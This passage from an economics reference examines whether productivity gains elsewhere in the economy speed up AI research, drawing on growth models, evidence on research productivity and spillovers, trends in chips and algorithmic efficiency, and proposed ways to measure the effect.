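Cunningham and colleagues add this dependence in a larger version of the model. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing. Companies can use that computing to run experiments, run AI systems that do research, or train new systems. A larger economy also produces more data. Some of these feedback loops can improve AI even if nobody discovers a better algorithm, because higher output pays for more training.

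The model assumes that yearly additions to computing and data rise one-for-one with output. This assumption describes purchases and data collection, not a full transfer of productivity gains to AI research. Output and general productivity affect AI discovery only through these inputs, so phi is zero.

Output here can mean either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. If it means GDP, AI has to make the whole economy richer before the loop works. But a single company can earn more and buy more chips as its products improve, even if GDP hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues say these effects within companies are self-evidently already happening.

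The choice makes a large difference in a calculation made for this reference. The calculation uses their full condition, in which the core loop and the economic loops must add up to more than one. It assumes that computing accounts for two thirds of research cost, and it leaves out data. With a 9 per cent productivity gain per point, the core loop contributes 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. For computing to supply the remaining 0.41, each point on the index would have to raise output by nearly 4 per cent.

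If output means GDP, the 16-point improvement since early 2025 would have had to make the economy about 85 per cent larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. Even if the 16-point improvement had already produced that gain, the economic loops would add less than 0.01 to the sum.

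Measuring by revenue leads to the opposite conclusion. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the 16 points took 12 to 19 months, revenue grew by about 7 to 11 per cent per point, well above the required 4 per cent.

This is not good evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Some of the revenue came from new customers and larger data centres rather than from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues also note that investors provide most of the money that AI companies spend. A company may gain revenue by taking customers from its rivals, which doesn't help the industry as a whole. One company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry may not be able to.

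Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the model without economic loops, mainly for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. That is reasonable if output means GDP, but less convincing for a single company, since they also cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Their calibration includes some of the effect of past chip purchases, because they count computing for experiments as part of research effort, but it doesn't allow better AI to lead to further purchases.

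Full transfer would strengthen the GDP loops but would not change the answer. If all the extra output counted as higher general productivity and beta were one, the required rise in output would fall from nearly 4 per cent per point to about 2.4 per cent. The 16 points would still have had to make the economy about 47 per cent larger. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the opposite concern, that productivity may grow too slowly to sustain ever larger AI research budgets.

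### How the models compare

The table also includes the network model by Davidson and colleagues.

| Model | Route from general productivity to AI research | Size assumed | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues, single stock of ideas | The same ideas help production and research, and output pays for machines | Direct effect of 1 − beta, with the value left open | Research suggesting that new ideas are getting harder to find, but no specific estimate |
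| Aghion and colleagues, cognitive and physical productivity | None | Zero | None, as the equations are an illustration |
| Jones and Tonetti | Better machines take over research tasks | Limited by tasks that people still do | American productivity data, with ChatGPT's estimates of past automation |
| Davidson and Houlden | None, and computing stays constant | Zero | None for the zero, though they call constant computing conservative |
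| Chan and colleagues | None in the software loop | No term for it | Historical estimates of the return to AI research, but none of the transfer |
| *GATE* | Output pays for AI investment | No productivity growth from sources other than AI | None, as Epoch AI left it out for simplicity |
| Cunningham and colleagues | None in the core loop; in the larger model, output adds computing and data | No direct spillover, but additions to computing and data rise one-for-one with output | A standard assumption from growth theory, with no calibration of the economic loops |
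| Davidson and colleagues | Output pays for computing | Direct spillovers of zero in the baseline | Estimates of returns to research, but none of the spillovers |

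## What does evidence from other industries show?

Economists have used two methods to study how earlier knowledge helps research. Some estimate beta by comparing an industry's progress with the research behind it. Others track knowledge as it moves from one firm or field to another, which comes closer to measuring phi.

### How fast research productivity has fallen

The best-known estimates of beta come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the pay of a skilled worker. If Romer's linear equation were right, research productivity would stay constant as technology advanced.

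"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses total factor productivity to measure technology in the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers has grown about 23-fold, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen about 41-fold, or 5.1 per cent a year. Total factor productivity grew by roughly 1.65 per cent a year over the same period, so each 1 per cent rise in it came with a fall of about 3.1 per cent in research productivity (5.1 ÷ 1.65). This is the beta of 3.1 used earlier for general research, and it assumes that lambda is one.

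For chips, Bloom and colleagues used Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 6.8 per cent a year. Because the growth rate held steady, research productivity fell by the same 6.8 per cent a year. Beta is therefore 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2.

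Research productivity thus fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet the beta for chips is far lower. This is because beta measures how much harder research gets per unit of progress, and the chip industry made much more progress. In a calculation made for this reference, an economy whose productivity has doubled needs 8.6 times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate, while a chip industry that has doubled its transistor density needs only 1.15 times as many.

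Some of this gap comes from the choice of units. If a chip with twice as many transistors is only 1.41 times as useful to its buyer, usefulness grows by 17.5 per cent a year and beta doubles to 0.4, which is still a small fraction of 3.1.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming, medicine and the accounts of individual firms. Their paper set off a long argument, mostly about what causes the pattern. An essay published by the OECD finds considerable agreement that constant research effort, measured in this way, has not produced constant percentage gains.

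### What a beta of 3.1 leaves open

The evidence against a linear net effect of the economy's ideas on its own discoveries is strong, but it doesn't show how much each field gains from the others, because growth data reveal only the net effect, as in the single-sector model. If many fields improve at the same rate, a net figure of 3.1 is consistent with either a beta of 3.1 in each field and no spillovers, or a beta of 4.1 and spillovers that add up to one.

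The correction for outside help is small for chips, but it can be large in an industry that improves slowly. For a crop whose yield doubles every 20 years (about 3.5 per cent growth a year), full transfer from general productivity raises beta by almost 0.5, according to a calculation made for this reference with lambda set to one. If crop breeders do get that much outside help, an economist who ignores it will underestimate how quickly new ideas in crop breeding are becoming harder to find.

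### Ideas or growth?

Bloom and colleagues use productivity growth to infer how many ideas research produces, which works only if a given increase in ideas always raises output by the same amount. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, drop that assumption and examine separately how well firms turn research into ideas and ideas into growth. They count ideas using patents, and link successful US patent applications from 1977–2016 to Census Bureau records covering most private employers.

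Their data show the familiar puzzle of research inputs tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per dollar of research spending rose, as did two measures that allow for quality. One counts citations from other firms' patents, and the other counts "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

Fort and colleagues adjust research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled workers' wages. They consider this the cautious choice because it counts researchers who are more skilled as a larger input.

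Earlier economists found that patents per researcher had fallen. Fort and colleagues also find a fall in patents per research dollar when they include only publicly traded firms, but those firms account for a shrinking share of patents. Invention has also moved out of manufacturing, whose share of breakthroughs dropped from 73 to 12 per cent. A study limited to manufacturers or publicly traded firms therefore misses a growing part of American invention.

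Within a given firm, 1 per cent more research spending went with 0.26 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent more at the end. This elasticity resembles lambda, but it applies to one firm rather than a whole field. The relationship may not be causal, since a firm that spots a promising market might both spend more and patent more. But that could explain the increase in the elasticity only if the effect grew stronger over the decades.

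The researchers also tested whether firms in general were patenting less than their research spending would predict. Two of the 18 versions of this test showed a statistically significant long-run decline.

The second step, from ideas to growth, also held up. In the five years from 1977, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. In the five years from 2012, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth common to all firms weakened. Between 2007 and 2012, patents predicted sales growth of about 2 per cent for patenting firms, but their sales shrank by about 6 per cent.

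Patents per research dollar rose, which points to a beta below one rather than 3.1, if each patent stands for a fixed addition to technology and lambda is one. Suppose productivity rises by 1 per cent a year for 40 years. With a beta of 3.1, a unit of research effort would produce 57 per cent fewer discoveries at the end than at the start, according to a calculation made for this reference. With a beta of 0.5, it would produce about 22 per cent more, so the rise in patents per dollar does not imply a beta of zero, and steady growth could still need an ever larger research force. Fort and colleagues make the related point that more research spending predicts more patents each year, but not necessarily faster growth in the stock of patents.

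Bloom and colleagues could still be right if later patents add less to the economy than earlier ones did. Fort and colleagues answer that this would have weakened the link between patents and growth over time, but the link became stronger. However, they measure that link for the firm that owns the patent, and a firm can raise its sales by taking customers from a competitor, which adds nothing to the economy's productivity. Firms also keep many ideas secret instead of patenting them, and Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find.

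Their method cannot isolate phi because it treats the economy's stock of ideas as common to all firms. In any period, that stock affects every firm's patenting equally, so its effect cannot be separated from the effects of recessions, new patent rules and changes in public research funding.

Fort and colleagues, however, distinguish between spillovers that help a firm invent something and those that help it produce more without inventing anything. They suspect that the second kind declined after 2007, possibly because very large firms learned to keep competitors from using their ideas. Phi concerns only the first kind. For example, if a supermarket can no longer copy a rival's stock control system, its output falls, but laboratories still make as many discoveries as before.

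Goldschlag and Ozimek list other possible reasons for slower growth. The labour force has grown more slowly, which reduces the number of new firms, and established companies may use political connections to hold off competitors. The Asterisk magazine essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. If any of these explanations is right, an economist who blames the whole slowdown on research will overestimate beta.

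### Help from firms with similar technology

A competitor's research may give a firm useful knowledge, but it may also take away some of the firm's customers. Economists have to separate these two effects to measure spillovers between firms. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen did this by using the fact that firms with similar technology often sell different things. IBM and Intel, for example, patented in many of the same areas but mostly did not compete for customers.

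They studied several hundred American firms between 1981 and 2001. They measured how close firms were in technology by the types of patents they held, and how close they were in the market by the industries in which they sold their products. For each firm, they then added up other firms' research twice, first giving more weight to firms with similar technology and then to competitors. To help separate cause from correlation, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

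A 10 per cent increase in the accumulated research of other firms working on similar technologies raised a firm's productivity by about 1.9 per cent, compared with about 0.4 per cent for a 10 per cent increase in its own research. The first figure is higher partly because the other firms have far more research between them. Counting all the benefits, the estimated return to society on extra research was about 55 per cent, while the firm that paid for it earned about 21 per cent.

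These are among the best estimates of spillovers, because the tax changes had little to do with which technologies were promising. They show that the effect is positive and large. But the elasticity of 0.19 measures the effect of neighbours' research on a firm's output, so it is not an estimate of phi, which measures the effect of the whole economy's productivity on the rate of discovery. The method also gives firms in unrelated fields a weight of zero, so it cannot detect spillovers from those fields.

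Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan (2022) looked for spillovers between different technologies in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*. The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms, and some states add their own money, so similar firms received different amounts depending on where they were. Myers and Lanahan compared patenting across technologies and places without relying on citations. For each patent that recipients produced because of the grants, other inventors produced about three more, many of them in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted.

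This is direct evidence that outside research can raise discovery in a distant field, and it favours a phi above zero. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI research. The grants paid for new technology, while much of the growth in general productivity comes from better management or wider use of existing methods. The finding of three extra patents for each original one also does not give an elasticity, because it depends on how many inventors could benefit.

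Spillovers between firms do not seem to have declined. Brian Lucking, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2019) extended the earlier firm study in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* and found spillovers as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s. This seems to conflict with the decline that Fort and colleagues suspect. But their sample was publicly traded firms, the group in which Fort and colleagues found patenting least representative, so the two results may describe different parts of the economy.

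### What patent citations can measure

Patents usually cite earlier patents, so economists can use the citations to map which fields draw on which. In *Innovation Network* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr did this with 1.8 million American patents. They recorded how often each field cited each of the others between 1975 and 1994, then used this map and the growth of patenting in the cited fields to predict how many patents each field would produce after 1995.

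The predictions were good. Fields that had relied on fast-growing areas went on to patent more themselves. The map used for the predictions came from an earlier period, so the later boom in patents could not have created its links.

A common cause could still have affected patenting in both fields. If demand for mobile phones rises, companies will patent more batteries and more radio chips, so battery patents will help predict chip patents even if chip designers learn nothing from battery makers. The predictions also concern patent counts. They show that connected fields tend to move together, but not how much a 1 per cent rise in general productivity would add to discovery.

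Citations also don't measure how much an earlier invention helped a later one. If an inventor cites one patent that saved her ten years of work and another that saved her an afternoon, each counts as one citation. Patent examiners add other citations, sometimes to inventions she may never have heard of. Even when she did use the earlier work, to know how much discovery it added, an economist would have to know what she would have done without it.

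The problem becomes more serious in models that turn citations into elasticities. Ernest Liu and Song Ma, in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, mapped links between fields using more than 30 million patents from around the world. In their model, discovery in a field depends on its own researchers and on knowledge from all fields, including itself:

new discoveries = constant × researchers × (knowledge in field 1)^w1 × (knowledge in field 2)^w2 × …

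The exponents, w1, w2 and so on, come from the share of citations that go to each field, so they add up to one. Therefore, if knowledge in every field doubles, each researcher makes exactly twice as many discoveries, which is Romer's linear assumption applied across many fields.

Suppose 40 per cent of a field's citations go to its own earlier patents and 60 per cent go to other fields. If the model's exponents add up to one, it implies that a 1 per cent increase in all outside knowledge raises discovery by 0.6 per cent. If they add up to 0.5, the same citations imply an increase of 0.3 per cent. The modeller chooses this total, and citations determine only how it divides between fields, so neither the result of 0.6 nor the total of one is evidence for the size of the transfer.

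The assumption matters less for Liu and Ma, who ask how a country should divide its research spending. They find that a country that cares about long-run growth should spend more on the fields that others rely on most, which depends largely on how useful fields are relative to each other. To test full transfer, an economist would have to leave the total open and see whether discovery rises in proportion to outside knowledge.

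In *Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, Rachel Ngai and Roberto Samaniego (2011) build a growth model in which industries can differ in how much they gain from existing knowledge, how much equipment they use in research, and how strongly returns diminish as they do more research. They set these differences using American industry data. They found that diminishing returns to research were the main reason productivity grows faster in some industries than in others.

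Spillovers could be large even if they explain none of the differences between industries, because they could help every industry equally. In many growth models, for example, general productivity enters every industry's research in the same way. Economists can estimate phi by comparing industries only if some industries are more exposed to outside progress than others, and if they can measure that exposure without assuming its effect.

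### Inventions that improve research itself

Some inventions make it easier to invent other things. Economists call them "inventions of methods of invention". In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use three older technologies to explain how such inventions differ from other innovations.

The light bulb helped people see their work and avoid accidents. It raised productivity as it spread, but once almost every workplace had electric light, its direct contribution to growth ended. The electric dynamo had longer-lasting effects. Before it, factories carried power from a steam engine through belts, which determined where each machine could stand. Electric motors removed this constraint, and factory owners went on to find better layouts. The compound microscope changed research itself by letting scientists observe things nobody had been able to see.

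If each of these inventions had raised general productivity by 1 per cent, their effects on discovery would still have differed. A light bulb helps a biologist and a bookkeeper about equally, while a microscope does little for the bookkeeper but may open up a whole branch of biology, possibly long before it visibly affects output. This is another reason not to use the same phi for every kind of productivity growth.

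Baily and colleagues say that inventions like the microscope produce a sustained increase in productivity growth because they lower the cost of research. Under Jones's equation, growth eventually returns to its old rate, though technology stays at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. Suppose a new instrument doubles the rate of discovery for any given research effort, and lambda is one. According to calculations made for this reference, technology ends up about 25 per cent higher with a beta of 3.1, and 32 times as high with the chip industry's beta of 0.2. The same tool therefore raises technology far more in a field where ideas are running out slowly.

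Research tools may also affect how much knowledge from elsewhere a scientist can use. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) suggest that as the stock of knowledge grows, a single researcher can reach a smaller share of it. They model the amount within reach as the total stock raised to a power between zero and one. If the power is 0.5 and the world has 10,000 ideas, a researcher can reach 100. If the total doubles, the researcher can reach about 141.

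Researchers in this model look for useful combinations of ideas. In the version that leads back to Jones's equation, discoveries rise in proportion to the knowledge within reach, but doubling all knowledge raises the knowledge within reach, and therefore discovery, by only 41 per cent. Transfer might therefore be partial even if every idea were free to use. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the power relating knowledge within reach to total knowledge is below one because scientists increasingly specialise and work in larger teams, but they do not estimate it.

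Better search tools raise the power itself. In a calculation for this reference, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the number of ideas within reach from 100 to about 250. Without better search, the total stock of knowledge would have to grow more than sixfold for the same gain. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of scientific papers grows by 8 to 9 per cent a year. At that rate, sixfold growth takes more than 20 years. An improvement in search technology could therefore help scientists far more than its contribution to measured productivity suggests.

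Firm data contain one sign that the size of spillovers depends on the kind of innovation. Lucking and his co-authors found that spillovers between firms were temporarily larger from 1995 to 2004, when companies were adopting the internet and other digital technology. General productivity also grew unusually fast in that period. Agrawal and colleagues cite average American productivity growth of 1.03 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, compared with 0.57 per cent in the preceding quarter-century and 0.40 per cent in the following decade. An estimate of phi based on the digital boom alone could easily be higher than one based on the years on either side of it.

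## Has progress in other sectors sped up AI research?

A search for this report found no direct estimate of phi, the elasticity of AI discovery with respect to general productivity. The search covered only one large online archive of research papers, so an estimate may exist elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues collected published estimates for their model of AI progress, but they did not need one for phi because their model has no direct link from general productivity to AI discovery.

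There is indirect evidence that progress in a few other sectors has sped up AI research. The evidence is best for computer chips, which have decades of price and performance records, and poorest for ideas from other sciences, where much of it is anecdotal. Most of the measured effects come from things that AI laboratories buy, which phi leaves out.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

A laboratory can get more computing by spending more money or by getting more for each dollar, and only the second can come from progress in another sector. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

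These figures somewhat overstate what a laboratory gains. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Nvidia also receives most AI hardware spending and charges relatively high margins, so the average purchase delivers less performance per dollar than the best chip available. Laboratories don't benefit from the part of an improvement that a supplier keeps as profit.

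Better chips account for about a third of the growth in AI computing capacity and higher spending for two thirds, according to a calculation made for this reference. It uses the earlier estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and assumes that this stock measures total computing capacity. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, spending has to grow about 2.2-fold to make up the rest. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into shares that add up. At the two ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval, the share due to better chips is 26 and 42 per cent.

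Some of the improvement in chips comes from AI spending. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains to both general advances in semiconductor manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Chip makers would have had little reason to develop those designs if AI had remained a small field.

General productivity can explain only a small part of the rest. It grows by about 1 per cent a year, so chips have improved roughly 40 times as fast. Over ten years, a fixed budget would come to buy 54 times as much computing at Epoch AI's rate, but only 1.1 times as much if chips improved only as fast as general productivity.

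### How much discovery does computing buy?

A 54-fold increase in computing produces less than a 54-fold increase in discoveries. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) studied how AI progress has depended on computing and labour over about five decades. They measured computing by dividing each year's American investment in computers by that year's price of computing power, then adding up the years and subtracting depreciation. They measured labour by counting people employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. Both categories are much broader than AI, so the method assumes that AI's share of each has stayed constant.

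They combined the two inputs in a standard production function:

AI output = research productivity × computing^0.2 × labour^0.8

They compared its predictions with six measures of output. These were the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents, scores in chess, language modelling and image classification, and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of AI tasks and datasets.

Douglas and Verstyuk base the exponent of 0.2 on data from the American industry that sells scientific research and development services, not on AI data. They assume that each input earns a share of value added equal to its exponent. Employees in that industry receive about 80 per cent of the value added, which leaves 0.2 for all other inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk think 0.2 may be too high for computing, because it also includes inputs such as energy.

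Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power per dollar doubled about every two. An exponent of 0.2 on computing accounts for this, since output then doubles once for every five doublings of computing. But this calculation leaves out growth in the workforce. If the number of researchers also grew by 3 per cent a year, the equation would predict a doubling of output every seven and a half years. The full equation, which includes labour, still fits the long-run data fairly well, but two series that both rise for decades usually fit each other well.

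The index of AI performance doubled much faster, in roughly two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen. Their rough measure is Nvidia's revenue, which grew from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. The same equation is also unlikely to describe both paper counts and benchmark scores, because a paper count measures one year's work while a benchmark score reflects everything the field has learned so far.

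Douglas and Verstyuk find that falling prices accounted for almost all the growth in computing in their data. Their figure is higher than the recent estimate of one third because their data cover all American computers over a much longer period. For most of AI's history, researchers seem to have gained mainly from cheaper computing, but investors' money has mattered more in the recent boom.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a similar elasticity for computer vision, 0.15 to 0.18. Their estimate was 0.11 to 0.14 for image classification alone and about 0.25 for object detection. The combined figure barely changed when they compared models published within six or eighteen months of each other instead of within a year. The relationship may not be entirely causal, because teams with more computing power may also have had better data or engineers, though the estimates account for the researchers'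 track records.

If the elasticity is between 0.15 and 0.2, chips that improve by 49 per cent a year raise the rate of AI discovery by 6 to 8 per cent a year on a fixed budget, according to a calculation made for this report. After ten years, discovery would be 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast. If general productivity grew by 1 per cent a year and those gains carried over fully to AI research, discovery would be only about 10 per cent faster after the same decade.

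### Algorithms that need large computers

Computing may also have contributed to progress that people usually credit to better algorithms. According to one estimate, algorithms for training language models improved so much between 2012 and 2023 that reaching a given level of performance took only one 22,000th as much arithmetic. In a later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

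The researchers began with small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computing the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch to Transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, made a 7.9-fold difference. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for inventions they did not test, such as better training data, the total stayed below 100-fold.

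They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and added the other improvements, including a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and the better balance, both of which help larger models more. For a small model trained with 10^16 arithmetic operations, the gain could be only about 20-fold.

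Another calculation made for this reference separates the effect of better chips from that of bigger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, training compute takes ten years to grow from 10^16 operations to their 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22. The calculation assumes that the efficiency gain follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale between those two points, and that Epoch AI's 49 per cent applies throughout.

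| What grew over the ten years | Growth in computing per training run | Efficiency gain from the same algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor budgets | None | 20-fold |
| Better chips only | 54-fold | about 85-fold |
| Bigger budgets and longer runs only | about 24,000-fold | about 790-fold |
| Both | 1.3 million-fold | 3,360-fold |

The inventions are the same in every row. If chips had improved but budgets had stayed flat, developers would have had about an 85-fold gain from these inventions, a small fraction of the gain they actually seem to have had.

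The 3,360-fold estimate is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and extrapolated the results far beyond that size, so a small error in the trend becomes a large one at the scale of 2023. The earlier estimate is also 6.5 times as large as theirs, and they suggest that better data and many small inventions they didn't test may explain the gap.

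These results make phi harder to estimate. Suppose a company keeps using the same modern algorithm but trains a larger model every year. The algorithm would appear to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, even though nobody has discovered anything, but it wouldn't improve at all when measured against a standard Transformer. So if a richer economy pays for larger training runs, the usual measure of AI software could rise without any knowledge spilling over.

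Computing can also help with discovery. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm's benefits may appear only in a large model, so a laboratory without much computing could discard a useful algorithm after testing it in a small one. In this respect, a large computer is a research instrument that laboratories have to buy, like a microscope.

### AI that designs chips

AI can also improve the chips it runs on, which would strengthen the hardware loop in Davidson and colleagues' network model. The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the large components of a chip. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that it could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as one by human engineers. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips.

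Other chip designers have disputed the results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested a public version of the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and found that older optimisation methods often did better. Google's researchers replied that the team had not first trained the system on other chips and had given it too little computing power. Google's continued use of the system suggests it is useful there, but does not show how much better it is than the alternatives.

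The feedback loop depends on how much more computing each dollar buys because of AI. If better layouts made every AI chip 5 per cent more efficient for the same price (an assumed figure, not a measurement of AlphaChip), the gain would equal about six weeks of progress at Epoch AI's rate. With an elasticity of 0.2, it would raise AI discovery by about 1 per cent. A single gain of this size would hardly affect the loop. For a larger effect, AI would have to keep finding new gains in every generation of chips, or take over more of the work of designing and making them.

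### Software, data and borrowed ideas

Laboratories get many of their software tools for free, so their spending is a poor measure of how much those tools help. Python, the programming language most AI researchers use, began as a general-purpose language in the early 1990s, long before the current AI boom. This example is anecdotal. Without Python, AI researchers would have used another language, and nobody knows how much slower their work would have been.

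The usual measure of AI software also misses some useful tools. Gundlach and colleagues cite FlashAttention, a program that saves time and energy without reducing the number of arithmetic operations. The measure also misses techniques that make training less likely to fail. If a tool cuts experiment setup from a day to an hour, researchers can try more ideas, but the measured efficiency of their algorithms improves only when one of those ideas works.

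Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training data in which most older web text collections were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency. A newer collection's creators claim a tenfold gain. These numbers mainly measure how well AI researchers selected and cleaned the text. To find out what the rest of society contributed by writing more, a researcher could apply the same cleaning method to equal amounts of web text from 2012 and 2023 and compare models trained on each.

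AI research has borrowed ideas from other sciences. The basic idea behind diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, came from physicists' work on how particles spread out. Early neural networks were loosely modelled on nerve cells. These examples make a phi of exactly zero less plausible, at least if other sciences advance along with general productivity. But writers choose them because the borrowing succeeded, and leave out borrowed ideas that led nowhere and outside ideas that AI researchers later found for themselves.

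Experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues can measure the value of a particular refinement. They found, for example, that a better version of gradient descent reduced the computing a small model needed by less than half. They also cite a study in which the older version came close to the newer one when carefully tuned. The same method would not work for gradient descent itself, because removing it would leave almost nothing to compare.

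Frank, Wang and colleagues traced the references in AI papers back to the 1950s in *The Evolution of Citation Graphs in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019). Early AI researchers drew heavily on fields such as philosophy, whereas modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. This suggests that outside help now comes from a fairly narrow set of neighbouring fields. As with patents, though, citations do not measure how much those fields help.

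Economists have also studied the opposite effect, that of AI on other sciences. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bianchini and others that scientific papers using deep learning received more citations on average but combined existing ideas in less novel ways. Such results could help estimate the spillover from AI software to general research, but they can't help estimate phi.

### Why aggregate data cannot settle the question

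Even a perfect spillover from general productivity would be almost invisible in the overall record of AI progress. The calculation below, made for this reference, uses the equation for steady growth given earlier. It assumes that AI software triples every year, which is a continuous rate of about 110 per cent, that general productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, and that beta and phi both equal one:

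110 per cent = contribution of research effort + 1 per cent

Full transfer therefore accounts for 1 of the 110 percentage points, or about 0.9 per cent of AI progress. Without it, AI software would improve 2.97-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

No existing measurement is precise enough to detect this difference. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list include 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 2.1-fold. These estimates differ partly because some cover only the main stage of training and others cover the whole process. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the lowest and the highest is more than 150 times as large as the effect of changing phi from zero to one.

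Even with better measurements of AI software, an economist would still have to know the contribution of research effort to within a fraction of a percentage point. But the earlier estimate of staff growth ranges from twofold to threefold a year, a gap of about 40 percentage points in continuously compounded growth.

More years of data would help only slightly. Any spillover from general productivity would be part of the research productivity term in Douglas and Verstyuk's equation. With full transfer, general productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would raise that term by about 65 per cent in 50 years. The number of papers and patents rose about 32-fold over the same period. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate only the term's average, though they accept that it might be growing, so their equation's reasonable fit is not evidence that phi is zero.

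The spillover would also be hard to measure by comparing booms with slowdowns. If general productivity grew 2 percentage points faster than usual, full transfer would eventually add 2 points to the 110. But a boom also brings in investment, which laboratories would spend on staff and chips, and that extra spending could easily have a larger effect than the spillover.

The results change if general productivity begins to grow much faster. The next table shows how fast AI software would grow once it had adjusted to this, which would take about two years. The table keeps the contribution of research effort and the value of beta the same.

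| Growth of general productivity | Yearly improvement in AI software, no transfer | Yearly improvement, full transfer | Share of software growth due to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2.97-fold | 3.0-fold | 0.9% |
| 5% a year | 2.97-fold | 3.1-fold | 4% |
| 10% a year | 2.97-fold | 3.3-fold | 8% |
| 30% a year | 2.97-fold | 4.0-fold | 22% |

In the last row, AI software on the path with full transfer would pull ahead of the other path by a factor of about 4.5 every five years. Two modellers could agree on everything that has happened so far and still make very different forecasts for an economy growing at 30 per cent, because they could choose different values of phi and historical growth rates wouldn't show which was right.

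### Studies that could measure the transfer

Measuring phi requires a case where outside knowledge improved for some AI teams but not for others, while the teams' staff and computing stayed the same. Without such a case, a researcher has to know how staff and computing changed and how much each contributed to discovery.

Unexpected changes in supply could help with the second task. Suppose a storm delays one company's data centre by six months, while a competitor's opens on time. If the two had been progressing at similar rates, the difference in their progress afterwards would indicate how much computing matters. The study of the Diamond Light Source, the British X-ray machine, made this kind of comparison. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so one delay would provide weak evidence, but university groups that share computing centres would offer many more cases.

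Researchers can use a supply shock to computing to measure the effect of purchases. To measure phi itself, they need a change that affects outside knowledge, such as a government requiring chemists to publish data and software that they had kept private. They could then compare AI groups that work on related problems with groups that have no use for chemistry, before and after the change. The timing of the change would have to be unrelated to AI, since a rule introduced because AI was about to transform chemistry would make the spillover look larger than it was.

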